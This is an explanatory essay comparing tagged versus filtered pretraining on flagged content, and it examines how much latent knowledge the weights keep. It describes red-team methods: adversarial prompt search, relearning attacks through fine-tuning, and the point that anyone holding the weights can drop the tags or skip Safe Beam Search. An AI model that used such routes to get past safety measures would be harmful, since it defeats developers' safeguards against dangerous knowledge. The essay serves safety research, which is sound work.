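# What language models still know about flagged content: tagged versus filtered pretraining

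## Two ways to treat flagged text in pretraining

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first phase of training, on text gathered mainly from the web. Some of this text is unwanted, such as insults, pornography, private addresses, and laboratory instructions that could help someone build a weapon. Developers use word lists or classifiers to flag unwanted text in the corpus. Filtering removes the flagged text before training starts. Tagging, mostly known in the research literature as conditional training, keeps it in the corpus and attaches a special token or string that marks what kind of text it is, so that the developer can later prompt the model to produce only acceptable text.

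Filtering and tagging can both reduce the amount of unwanted text a model produces. Filtering removes flagged content before training, while tagging keeps all of it in the corpus under a label. The baseline for both is a model trained on the same unfiltered corpus without tags. Filtering is routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, lists the removal of sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus. Tagging harmful text is less common, and most of the evidence on it comes from small research models.

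### Training on the next token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary: common words, fragments of rarer ones, punctuation marks. The StepFun Team (2026), in *Step 3.5 Flash*, gives a vocabulary of 128,896 tokens for its large open model. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next one. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts the weights, the model's numerical parameters, so that this token becomes more probable. The quantity that training drives down is the next-token loss. For a text of $n$ tokens, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write it as

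$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all tokens before the $i$-th and $\theta$ for the weights. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss; one to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. A text can only change the weights through its loss, so a text with no loss teaches the model nothing.

To generate text, a program repeatedly draws a token according to the model's probabilities and appends it to the text. When asked for the capital of Australia, a well-trained model puts most of the probability on Canberra, as Keskar and colleagues illustrate, but leaves some on Melbourne and Sydney. Each output is therefore a sample from what the model could write.

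Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text in the manner of its corpus. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a much smaller set of examples, usually dialogues that turn the base model into an assistant. Step 3.5 Flash was pretrained on 17.2 trillion tokens, while its supervised fine-tuning set held 7.23 billion, or roughly one token for every 2,400 in pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that the assistant's values usually enter only during fine-tuning, and that later training can erode them. This is why both filtering and tagging intervene during pretraining.

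### One flagged post, dropped or labelled

In practice, developers use automated tools to identify unwanted text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits four of them, including a list of sexual vocabulary used to filter the C4 web corpus and the toxicity classifier that ships with the Dolma corpus. Classifiers return a score, so the developer must also choose a threshold. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that removing C4 documents with toxicity scores above 0.2 left 85% of the documents, while a threshold of 0.1 left 57% and 0.05 left only 22%. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) also cites findings that toxicity detectors overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority identity. When a harmless document is flagged by mistake, filtering removes it from the training data, while tagging keeps it but teaches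 the model to associate it with the wrong label.

In an invented three-sentence forum post, the first sentence is a question about how to fix a bicycle brake, the second is an insult to another user, and the third is a correct answer to the question. A toxicity classifier scores them 0.01, 0.93 and 0.02.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, give the objectives for both treatments. They split a document $x$ into segments $x^1, \dots, x^{|x|}$, which are sentences in prose and lines in program code, and give each segment a reward $R(x^i)$. For toxicity the reward is the classifier's score with a minus sign. Ordinary pretraining maximises $\log \pi_\theta(x)$, the log-probability of the whole document under the model, which is the next-token loss with its sign reversed. Filtering changes this to

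$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x) = k(x)\,\log \pi_\theta(x)$$

where $k(x)$ is 1 if the average reward of the document's segments lies above a threshold $t$, and 0 if it does not. The average reward of the forum post is −0.32. If the threshold is −0.1, the post falls below it, the objective is zero, and the weights never register any of the three sentences. The repair advice goes out with the insult.

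Averaging can also let flagged text through. If the thread had another 27 harmless sentences, each with a score of 0.01, the average reward would be −0.04, so the thread would pass and the filtered model would train on the insult. A filtered model has therefore trained on less flagged content, and how much less depends on the classifier, the threshold and the unit of removal. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use the smallest possible unit, filtering out single tokens and keeping the rest of the document.

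There are two ways to keep a model from being trained to predict flagged text. Korbak and colleagues discard the flagged documents and repeat the remaining ones until the filtered model has trained on as many tokens as the others. Minder and colleagues keep the harmful documents in the training batches, so that the batches match those of the unfiltered run exactly, but switch off the loss on every token in them. Harmful documents made up 5.5% of the tokens, so the filtered model learned from 5.5% fewer tokens. Any comparison between a filtered model and another model is therefore affected by either the repeated clean text or the smaller amount of text learned from, depending on the method.

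Under tagging the post stays whole. Each sentence receives a control token $c^i$ in front of it, a "good" tag if its reward reaches the threshold and a "bad" tag if it does not. The forum post becomes good tag, question, bad tag, insult, good tag, answer. The objective is the log-probability of the entire string, tags included:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^{|x|}, x^{|x|})$$

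Since this probability breaks down token by token, the model has to predict the bad tag from the question about the brake, and then each word of the insult given that tag. So it learns both the flagged words and the contexts in which they tend to appear.

For a document of a single segment the relation between the methods fits on one line:

$$\pi(x) = \pi(\text{good})\,\pi(x \mid \text{good}) + \pi(\text{bad})\,\pi(x \mid \text{bad})$$

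Ordinary pretraining fits the left-hand side, the mixture of all text. Conditional training fits each term on the right, while filtering roughly fits only $\pi(x \mid \text{good})$. The developer of a tagged model also wants to sample from $\pi(x \mid \text{good})$. Because both methods are meant to produce the same output, the output alone is a poor guide to what the weights contain.

To draw from the good term, Korbak and colleagues began each generation with the marker for a new document followed by the good tag. That tag applies only to the first sentence. The model has also learned to predict tags, so after a sentence or two it could generate a bad tag and continue with bad text. For toxicity and personal data, they therefore blocked both tags by setting their probability to zero at every step. For their third task, Python code that follows the official style guide, they blocked only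 the bad tag, let the model write a good tag before each new line, and deleted the good tags afterwards. They also left a random 1% of sentences untagged in training, because a model trained only on tagged text handles ordinary text slightly worse. Generation under these rules is the tagged model's default behaviour, the way it is meant to be used. Korbak and colleagues found that text generated this way contained up to ten times less undesirable content than text from an unfiltered model.

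### Forms of the tag

The simplest form is one tag per document. Gehman and colleagues put a "toxic" or "nontoxic" token at the start of each document, and Keskar and colleagues put a code at the start of each training sequence of 256 or 512 tokens. A single tag is easy to add, but it doesn't separate the parts of a document, so the forum post would carry one label for both its insult and its repair advice. Korbak and colleagues report that tagging single sentences or lines worked substantially better than using coarser tags.

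*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scatters the tag instead, inserting a warning token at random positions in text that a classifier marks as unsafe and leaving safe text untagged. The warnings amount to 5% of the sequence length, so a 1,000-token passage receives about 50. Of the three rates tested (3%, 5% and 10%), 5% gave the lowest attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with, though the training mix also contained rewritten harmful text, refusal dialogues and moral lessons.

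When warning tags are scattered through a text instead of placed at its start, the model trains on the words before the first tag just as an unfiltered model would, because it reads from left to right. Safe text has no tag of its own, so there is also no tag to put before a prompt to steer the model toward safe output. Maini and colleagues instead use a decoding procedure called Safe Beam Search, which keeps several candidate continuations. At each step, it computes the probability that the warning token would come next for each candidate, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and keeps the most likely continuations from the rest. To preserve the model's association between the warning and flagged text through fine-tuning, they also added some tagged examples to the fine-tuning data.

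Minder and colleagues use a method that resembles tagging less closely. At a random point in a harmful document, they insert a special token followed by a short comment, 53 tokens on average, in which a well-meaning first-person voice reflects on the preceding text. The model trains on both the document and the comment, so the harmful text stays in the training data, as it does with tagging. They treat an equal volume of harmless text the same way, so the special token marks only a change of speaker, and any judgment of the text appears in the comment.

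### A short history of control tokens

Control tokens were first used to control style. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 GB of text in which every sequence began with a code for its source. Prompted with "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene after the code for horror fiction and a positive review after the code for product reviews. Web addresses also served as codes, and an invented address could set the topic or date of the text. The model could also use the codes to estimate which part of its training data a given passage most resembled.

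Gehman and colleagues applied the idea to toxicity in 2020. They continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents, each beginning with a token that marked its toxicity. Given toxic prompts, the original GPT-2 had a 0.88 probability of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Tagged training, with the "nontoxic" token placed before the prompt, lowered this only to 0.84. Continuing pretraining on only non-toxic documents instead lowered it to 0.59. Filtering did better in this experiment, but both methods were late corrections to a model that had already trained on its whole original corpus without filtering or labels. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues used tags from the start of pretraining, in models with 124 million parameters.

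Google trained a large model, PaLM 2, with control tokens, also in 2023. Korbak and colleagues cite it in their conclusion as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

More recent uses of labels have mostly aimed at better performance. Step 3.5 Flash, which has 196 billion parameters with 11 billion active per token, was trained with a readable line of metadata before each example, giving its content type (code, book, paper, web page), language, domain and source. For the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model had to predict the metadata as well as the text. The StepFun Team then kept the metadata in the input but removed it from the loss, hypothesizing that the model had already learned to use it. The team's stated purpose was data efficiency, and none of the fields it lists is a label for harm. The team also filtered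 out the lower quality tiers of its web data. Its model shows that labels are practical at the scale of trillions of tokens, but provides no evidence about their effect on flagged content.

*Introspective X Training* (2026) compares tagging and filtering for lower-quality text. Models trained on this text with a quality token outperformed models trained without it, and the gap widened with more computing power. All the models in this comparison received quality tokens, so the result isolates the value of keeping the text. It is also the clearest argument for tagging, because it shows that a model can learn from text nobody wants it to imitate.

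### When silence is not enough

For insults, that tradeoff may be a good one. A model that could write an insult but doesn't is doing what its developer wanted. Other flagged content is dangerous if the model knows it at all. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Text related to biological threats is removed from the training data so that the knowledge is missing from the weights. The filtered models were harmless on this subject and hard to tamper with. For toxicity and compliance with harmful requests, the paper cites experiments by Maini and colleagues, among others, in which filtering seems not to have given such protection. Rathi and Radford start from a similar worry, that developers mostly reduce undesired capabilities after pretraining, using measures that adversaries can easily bypass.

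While a tagged model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can put the good tag before every prompt and block the bad one. But anyone who has the weights can omit the good tag, use the bad one, or train the model further until the tags no longer matter. A model that merely does not output certain knowledge by default therefore does not help a safety proposal that requires the knowledge to be absent. Conditional training encourages the model to store flagged content, but the training objective does not determine how much ends up in the weights or how easily someone could extract it. How much more knowledge of flagged content does a tagged model contain than its default behaviour shows, and how much more than a filtered model trained on the same corpus?

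## What latent knowledge means and how the gap is measured

Saying that a model "knows" flagged content can mean that it tends to produce flagged text, that it recognises such text in a prompt, that it has the facts the text contains, or that it lacks those facts but can learn them with a little fine-tuning. Latent knowledge here has the third meaning. It is information from flagged content that is stored in the weights and that some procedure can bring out, whether or not the model shows it by default. The other three need to be kept separate because a test of one can easily be mistaken for a test of latent knowledge.

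*Deep Ignorance* uses part of this distinction to explain why filtering worked against dangerous biology, while the filtered models of Maini and colleagues were sometimes easier to attack with certain prompts than unfiltered ones. The paper speculates that toxicity and compliance are propensities, which a model can display without precise knowledge, whereas it can learn a scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it. The results it tries to reconcile come from quite different models.

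### Recognition, shortcuts and inference

A content moderation model should detect insults but never write them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) built something close to this in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They used OLMo 1B, an open model whose pretraining corpus had already been filtered for toxicity, and repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining. This time, they replaced about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. They trained one version normally on all of this text. Another version had the toxic sentences in its context but no loss on them, so it learned to predict only the harmless words that followed. They measured production by scoring the toxicity of each model's continuations of 2,000 prompts, and recognition by training probes on 8,000 comments and testing them on 2,000 others. The version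 without loss on toxic sentences wrote significantly less toxic text than the normally trained version, and its probes recognised toxic comments better. Neither version was trained with tags, but the result shows that recognition can improve without training a model to produce the text.

A model can also recognise a subject it knows nothing about. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models could reliably identify text from the removed domain. They suggest that these models learn to separate tokens they have trained on from tokens they have not, which would also explain why the models offer no fine control over several removed domains at once. A filtered model that refuses every question on virology may therefore know no virology. Insults are different because they mostly consist of words the model has seen in other text. Rathi and Radford cite earlier findings that models pretrained on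 less toxic text are worse at classifying toxicity.

A model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly but can't explain its answers may know the material, or it may be using a shortcut. *Deep Ignorance* measures hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on biology related to weapons. It reports that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The researchers dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a cloze version with 1,076 questions, which compares how probable the model finds each answer without ever showing it the options together. Filtered models scored at chance on the cloze version. When the researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, scores often went up. They suspect that the false text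 had made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

But failing to explain an answer is not good evidence of ignorance either. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, a probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in those samples. *Structured but Silent* (2026) lists several other studies in which information in a model's activations did not reach its output.

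A model may also infer a fact that filtering removed. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions stating that a meaningless string such as "xyz" stood for a famous person. The model could then answer some questions about "xyz" by combining the definition with facts it had learned about the person elsewhere, although no single document contained both. A filtered model could infer a hazardous fact from permitted textbooks in the same way. This counts as knowledge because the model needs only the question in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, but that doesn't count as knowledge because the prompt supplied the fact.

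### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues give a definition of knowledge that allows measurement. For a question $q$, they take the set $\Omega$ of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and count how often a scoring function $S$ puts the correct one higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

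If the one correct answer outranks three of four wrong ones, $K_q$ is 0.75. The scoring function can be external, such as the probability the model gives to the words of the answer, or internal, such as the output of a probe. Control tasks help check that the probe has not simply learned the answers itself. $K$ depends on the scoring function, so the amount a model knows is undefined until the experimenter chooses an elicitation method.

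In three ordinary models without harm tags, internal scores showed on average 40% more knowledge than external ones, with 57% for a Gemma model and only 14% for a Llama model. Comparing a tagged model's probe score only with its own output would mistake a gap that exists without tagging for an effect of tagging, so the comparison has to include an unfiltered model.

### Why tagging should retain knowledge

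The argument that tagging retains knowledge has three premises. First, the training objective gives flagged text as much weight as ordinary training does. Second, a model can lower its loss on that text only by storing information from it. Third, prompts without the tag can retrieve that information.

The premise about weight follows from the objective for conditional training, which covers flagged and harmless words alike. Wang and colleagues criticise control tokens for this reason. The objection to the premise is that a tag changes what remains to be predicted. If a text $x$ has a property $c$ that anyone can infer from the text, then

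$$\log p(x) = \log p(x \mid c) + \log p(c)$$

and a tag that announces $c$ removes the need to learn $p(c)$ from the text itself. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 models on medical textbooks. Before each document they placed a line stating that an excerpt from a medical textbook followed, with no loss on the line itself. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the line cut the size of the gradient, the adjustment that training makes to the weights, from 1.93 to 1.13. So the model did learn less from the same text, but mainly less about its topic. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model expect medicine everywhere, while fine-tuning with the line barely changed its expectations. After roughly the first hundred tokens of a document, the loss fell equally in both cases. A tag therefore seems to spare the model the general character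 of a text and leave the details to be learned, which is what one would expect to produce a gap between behaviour and knowledge.

The premise about storage is clearest for facts that nobody could guess. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people whose birth dates they drew at random from 67,200 possibilities. A tag can't supply a person's birth date, so a model that hasn't stored the date has an average loss of at least $\ln 67{,}200 \approx 11.1$ on it, while a model that has stored it has almost none.

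Storage is limited, however, and a tag might lead a model to use it on other text. A later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), puts the limit at about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the 124-million-parameter models of Korbak and colleagues could hold about 248 million bits. The models were trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which leaves less than a tenth of a bit per token, so they must have discarded most of the detail. The same work found that placing the source's domain name before each text raised capacity significantly, because models learned to prioritize sources rich in knowledge. A harm tag could similarly lead a model to neglect insults, which contain few facts, but it might even increase the share of storage given to virology papers, which are full of them. Neither part of the series tested harm tags.

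The weakest premise is that prompts without the tag can retrieve the stored information. The best direct support comes from Zhang and colleagues, who fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 13 medical textbooks in turn and tested it without the introductory line, on 500 questions per subject. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, to 60.5% when the training text included the line, and to 60.1% when a meaningless random string replaced it. The model could therefore use what it had learned after a fixed context even when that context was absent. But this was fine-tuning on a small corpus, and every document in a given textbook had the same context. A tagged model also trains on much text after the good tag, where flagged facts rarely appear, so its training more strongly favors confining those facts to the bad tag.

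Krasheninnikov and colleagues found an effect of this kind. They used two random strings as tags, one on definitions consistent with the question-and-answer data and one on definitions that contradicted it. They then trained the model on new definitions, all correct, some with each tag. The model made more use of the definitions with the reliable tag, although its training loss on the two kinds was essentially the same, so equal loss doesn't guarantee equally usable knowledge. The difference was small, though, and those tags marked whether definitions were true. Hazardous biology is consistent with the rest of the corpus, so tagging it would not train the model to discount the text.

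Models can also fail to use what they have stored for reasons unrelated to tags. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on the rest. When the corpus had only one biography per person, the model memorised the biographies but answered almost none of the test questions correctly. Accuracy improved greatly when the corpus described each person in several wordings. A model may therefore store a flagged fact that occurs in a single document and still be unable to use it to answer questions. But the same would be true of an unfiltered model, so this lowers both models' scores and need not lower the tagged model's share.

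Facts that a tagged model produces only after the bad tag still count as latent knowledge. Anyone with the weights can add the tag, and a prompt that resembles flagged text may have the same effect, because the model infers from it which tag applies. Needing the tag affects how much work it takes to extract the facts. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) has a design that could measure this. It computes the probability of the same 32-token continuation with and without a document in front of the prompt, then separates passages that are extractable in every context from those that a context suppresses and those that appear only in a certain context. The same test with tags in place of the documents would show how much of the flagged knowledge depends on the tag.

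### The behaviour-knowledge gap

For a test score $K$ under a fixed elicitation method, retained knowledge is the tagged model's position between the filtered and the unfiltered model:

$$\text{retained knowledge} = \frac{K_{\text{tagged}} - K_{\text{filtered}}}{K_{\text{unfiltered}} - K_{\text{filtered}}}$$

Retained behaviour is the same fraction with $B$, the rate of flagged text in default outputs, in place of $K$. The behaviour-knowledge gap is retained knowledge minus retained behaviour. The following numbers are invented:

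| Model | Score on flagged knowledge | Flagged default outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 55 | 14% |
| Tagged | 52 | 2% |
| Filtered | 30 | 1% |

Retained knowledge is $(52-30)/(55-30) = 0.88$ and retained behaviour is $(2-1)/(14-1) \approx 0.08$, so the gap is 0.80. Tagging removed 92% of the behaviour that filtering removes, but only 12% of the knowledge. A gap of zero would mean knowledge and behaviour had fallen by the same share.

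"Fixed" means that all three models get the same prompts, the same kind of probe or the same fine-tuning recipe. For the tagged model, the experimenter must also choose whether to test with the good tag, the bad tag or no tag. Testing with only the good tag could give a low score for retained knowledge because it measures default behaviour a second time. Trying all three options and taking the highest score is closer to what an attacker would do, though the experimenter needs to confirm the chosen option on separate questions.

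Zhang and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of the first fraction, using the model before fine-tuning in place of the filtered model. Retained knowledge is $(60.5-53.5)/(60.3-53.5) = 1.03$ with the introductory line and 0.97 with the random string. With 6,500 questions in total, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so neither value differs reliably from 1. The gap cannot be calculated because these models had no flagged outputs to count.

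### Where the measure breaks

Both fractions become unstable when the unfiltered and filtered models score nearly the same. In the invented example, one extra point for the tagged model changes retained knowledge by 0.04. If the unfiltered model had scored 33 instead of 55, one extra point would change it by 0.33. In Zhang and colleagues' second set of tests, on general factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.390 both before and after ordinary fine-tuning, so the denominator is zero and retained knowledge is undefined. For behaviour, the denominator can be negative. The filtered models that were easier to attack than unfiltered ones would have a higher $B$ under those attacks, and the fraction would no longer describe a position between two reference points.

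Scores near chance cause a different problem. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate $g$. Its score is $k + (1-k)g$, and the difference between two models' scores is $(1-g)$ times the difference in $k$. Guessing cancels out of the fraction if $g$ is the same for all three models, but shortcuts can break this condition. Suppose the unfiltered model scores 55, and the filtered model guesses blindly and scores 25. A tagged model with no flagged knowledge could still score 46 if it has learned to pick the longest option, and its retained knowledge would come out as 0.70. Cloze tests reduce this risk, but they are harder, and a small model may score at chance on them even without filtering. *Deep Ignorance* trained its unfiltered model until it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, which left room for filtering to lower the score.

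The fractions also become uninformative after long fine-tuning. A short run can bring out what a model already knows, but a long run on flagged text teaches all three models the same facts, so their scores converge and the numerator and denominator both approach zero. The experimenter then has to measure how much training each model needs to reach a target score set in advance, counted in steps, tokens or money. If a tagged model reached a score of 50 after 100 steps and a filtered model after 6,000, their final scores would be equal, but the filtered model would have needed 60 times as many steps. The tagged model's result means little without the filtered model's, because general knowledge of biology also speeds up learning.

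The unit used to measure relearning also matters. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* ran for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors, which is cheap. Suitable text may be the larger expense, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. If a model has not reached the target when the run ends, the experiment gives only a lower bound on the training it needs to relearn the material.

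## How tagging and filtering change what a model says

Korbak and colleagues (2023) trained tagged, filtered and unfiltered models on the same corpora, so their experiments directly compare how the two methods affect behaviour. All the models had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the ideal amount for that size. These models are tiny by current standards, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the absolute scores.

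For toxicity and personal data, the researchers drew 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection. For code style, they used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub. They scored toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic. For personal data, they counted detected items, such as email addresses and phone numbers, per character. For code, they counted violations of Python's official style guide per character. They used the same tools to flag the training text and score the output, so any kind of insult that Detoxify misses was missed in both.

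### Scores without a prompt

Default behaviour was measured by sampling 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens from each model without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the unfiltered model and 0.0011 for the tagged model, a reduction of 92%. These scores are average probabilities, so 0.0141 could come from about 58 certainly toxic texts or from low probabilities across all 4,096. Scores for the most toxic samples fell by a similar factor.

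Korbak and colleagues plot the filtered models' scores without giving the numbers, but they state the ranking. Filtering ranked second to tagging on toxicity and personal data, and first on code style. The tagged model therefore scored below the filtered one on toxicity, which makes retained behaviour slightly negative there. If the filtered model had scored 0.002, for example, the fraction would be $(0.0011-0.002)/(0.0141-0.002) \approx -0.07$.

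The two methods did not flag the same text, however. The researchers tuned a separate threshold for each, and both were very strict. The filter dropped documents with an average toxicity above 0.00078, while a sentence got the bad tag if it scored above 0.00056. All three sentences of the forum post about the bicycle brake would get the bad tag, including the question, which scored 0.01. The good tag therefore marked only the mildest text in the corpus, and the filter must have removed many documents that few readers would call toxic. The result compares each method at its best setting, so it does not show how removing a fixed set of documents compares with tagging the same set.

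The timing of these methods also mattered. The researchers switched unfiltered models to one of the five methods after 50% or 90% of training, and used it for roughly the remainder. On personal data, tagging from the start scored 0.0013, while the best method applied from the halfway point scored 0.0018. The gap was wider when the switch came later. This may explain why Gehman and colleagues, who added tags only after GPT-2 was pretrained, found so little benefit.

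### Adversarial prompts

Besides sampling from their models without prompts, Korbak and colleagues tried to provoke them with prompts written by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. They began with a pool of prompts, which for toxicity came from a collection known to provoke toxic continuations, and scored each prompt by the average score of 512 responses. They then drew four prompts from the pool, favouring those with higher scores. For toxicity, a prompt that scored 0.2 higher than another was about seven times as likely to be drawn. InstructGPT received the four as examples and wrote 20 new prompts, which were added to the pool. The researchers ran ten rounds and repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model and task.

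After ten rounds, the tagged models' scores on toxicity and personal data were still up to ten times lower than those of the unfiltered models. Tagging and filtering were generally the most robust methods, except on toxicity, where unlikelihood training did better. Unlikelihood training explicitly lowers the probability of flagged words, but it also badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The attacks kept getting more effective against every model, and the average score had not clearly leveled off by the tenth round, so a more persistent attacker could push the scores higher.

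For toxicity, the best single prompt against the unfiltered model had an average score of 0.96, and the best against the tagged model had 0.16. For personal data, the tagged model had the higher score, 0.058 compared with 0.036 for the unfiltered model. The prompt that worked best on the tagged model was a list of five placeholder email addresses, identical except for a number. The model was probably continuing the list, since a score of 0.058 means one detection every 17 characters, and another such address with its comma takes about 15. The detector counts these addresses as leaked personal data, even though they may not belong to anyone in the training corpus.

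### What the benchmarks could detect

Both methods might also make a model worse at everything else. As a general check, Korbak and colleagues measured how much less probable each model found text by GPT-3 than GPT-3 itself did. For $N$ samples $x_i$ from GPT-3 this is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_i)}{\pi_\theta(x_i)}$$

and lower values are better. They used Codex, a related model for code, in place of GPT-3 on the code task. Tagging offered the best trade-off between this measure and the amount of flagged output on toxicity, and no method beat it on both counts on the other tasks. Filtering paid the largest penalty of all methods on personal data and code. The measure favours models that write like GPT-3, though, and GPT-3 had no training against flagged text.

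Results on other tests were more mixed. On LAMBADA, where models predict the last word of a passage, tagged models slightly outperformed unfiltered ones, while filtered models did worse, especially those filtered for toxicity. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, filtering did at least as well as tagging and was the only method to match the unfiltered model on the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts.

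The researchers then fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-data models on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark for language understanding. The toxicity models averaged 72.1 without tags or filtering, 71.4 with tags and 71.0 with filtering. The personal-data models averaged 72.1, 72.5 and 71.4, respectively. In both cases, tagging changed the average score less than filtering did.

These GLUE scores can't show whether the tagged models kept what they had learned from flagged text. The tasks involve judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, or whether one sentence follows from another. A model can learn to do these tasks from clean text, and each model also trained on labelled examples of every task before its test. A model with random initial weights and no pretraining averaged 53.4, so pretraining added 18.7 points in the unfiltered toxicity model and 17.6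 in the filtered one. Removing the flagged documents lowered the average by only 1.1 points, a difference too small to measure much of what a model knows about them.

Putting the GLUE averages into the formula for retained knowledge gives $(71.4-71.0)/(72.1-71.0) \approx 0.36$ for the toxicity models and $(72.5-71.4)/(72.1-71.4) \approx 1.57$ for the personal-data models. Neither result is meaningful, because the averages have standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.9 points across repeated fine-tuning runs, about as large as the denominators. GLUE does measure the general quality of a model's internal representations, which tagging reduced little, if at all.

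### Searching for a safe continuation

Maini and colleagues tested their scattered warning tokens in models with 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times the size of the 2023 models, and steered the output with Safe Beam Search.

Ordinary beam search keeps the $k$ most probable partial texts, called beams, and extends each of them by one token at a time. Safe Beam Search adds a check to every round:

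1. For each beam, the program takes the $N$ most probable next tokens and appends each one, which gives $k \times N$ candidates.
2. It adds the log-probability of the new token to the running total for the beam.
3. It runs the model once more on each candidate and reads off the probability that the warning token would come next.
4. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest warning probabilities.
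5. From the other half, it keeps the $k$ candidates with the highest total log-probability and starts again.

When the text is complete, the program returns the most probable beam. In an invented example with $k = 2$ and $N = 3$, the prompt is "The neighbour's dog barks all night, so I will". The two beams so far continue it with "talk" and "give it".

| Candidate | Total log-probability | Warning probability | Outcome |
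|---|---|---|---|
| talk to | −1.1 | 0.001 | kept |
| give it poison | −1.4 | 0.041 | discarded by the check |
| give it a | −1.9 | 0.002 | kept |
| give it some | −2.2 | 0.009 | discarded by the check |
| talk with | −2.9 | 0.001 | passes the check, but too improbable |
| talk back | −3.5 | 0.004 | discarded by the check |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "talk to" and "give it poison". The warning probabilities look small because the token filled only about 5% of positions even in unsafe passages. A perfectly trained model would therefore satisfy

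$$p(\text{warning next} \mid \text{text}) \approx 0.05 \times p(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{text})$$

so a value of 0.041 corresponds to a probability of about 82% that the passage is unsafe. The search turns the model into a classifier of its own drafts. That requires a model that recognises unsafe text, which it learned by training on such text.

The check compares candidates only with each other, so it discards half of them even when all are harmless and keeps half even when all are harmful. It also requires an extra pass through the model for every candidate. Because the check is part of the decoding program, anyone who has the weights can avoid it by using a different program.

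### Separating the tag from the data around it

Maini and colleagues first tested the models straight after pretraining, on harmful requests rewritten as texts to complete. The attack success rate was 44% for standard pretraining and 11% for their full safety pretraining. They then fine-tuned the models as assistants on data that included refusals. The rate fell to nearly zero for all of them, so it no longer clearly distinguished the pretraining methods.

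The differences returned after a further round of fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no connection to safety. The attack success rates after this step, on public sets of harmful requests, were as follows:

| Pretraining data | Warning tokens | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | none | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only | none | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten unsafe text | none | 33.6% |
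| The same, with refusal dialogues | none | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | none | 20.0% |
| Full safety pretraining | pretraining and fine-tuning | about 8% |
| Standard pretraining | fine-tuning only | about 30% |

Most of the reduction from 38.8% to about 8% came from three kinds of synthetic data, not from the tag. These were unsafe text that a language model had rewritten with context and explanations, dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and moral lessons in the style of web articles. Together they lowered the rate to 20.0%, which accounts for about 19 of the 31 percentage points and leaves about 12 for the last step.

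Those 12 points are an upper estimate of the tag's effect as a label, because the last step also put tagged examples into the fine-tuning data. It probably returned original unsafe passages to the training mix as well, since there must be unsafe text for the warning tokens to mark, whereas the data for the 20.0% model had been built up from the safest documents. The order of the steps also matters, because refusal dialogues were already in the data when the tag was added. They may have reduced the tag's added effect, or the two may have reinforced each other.

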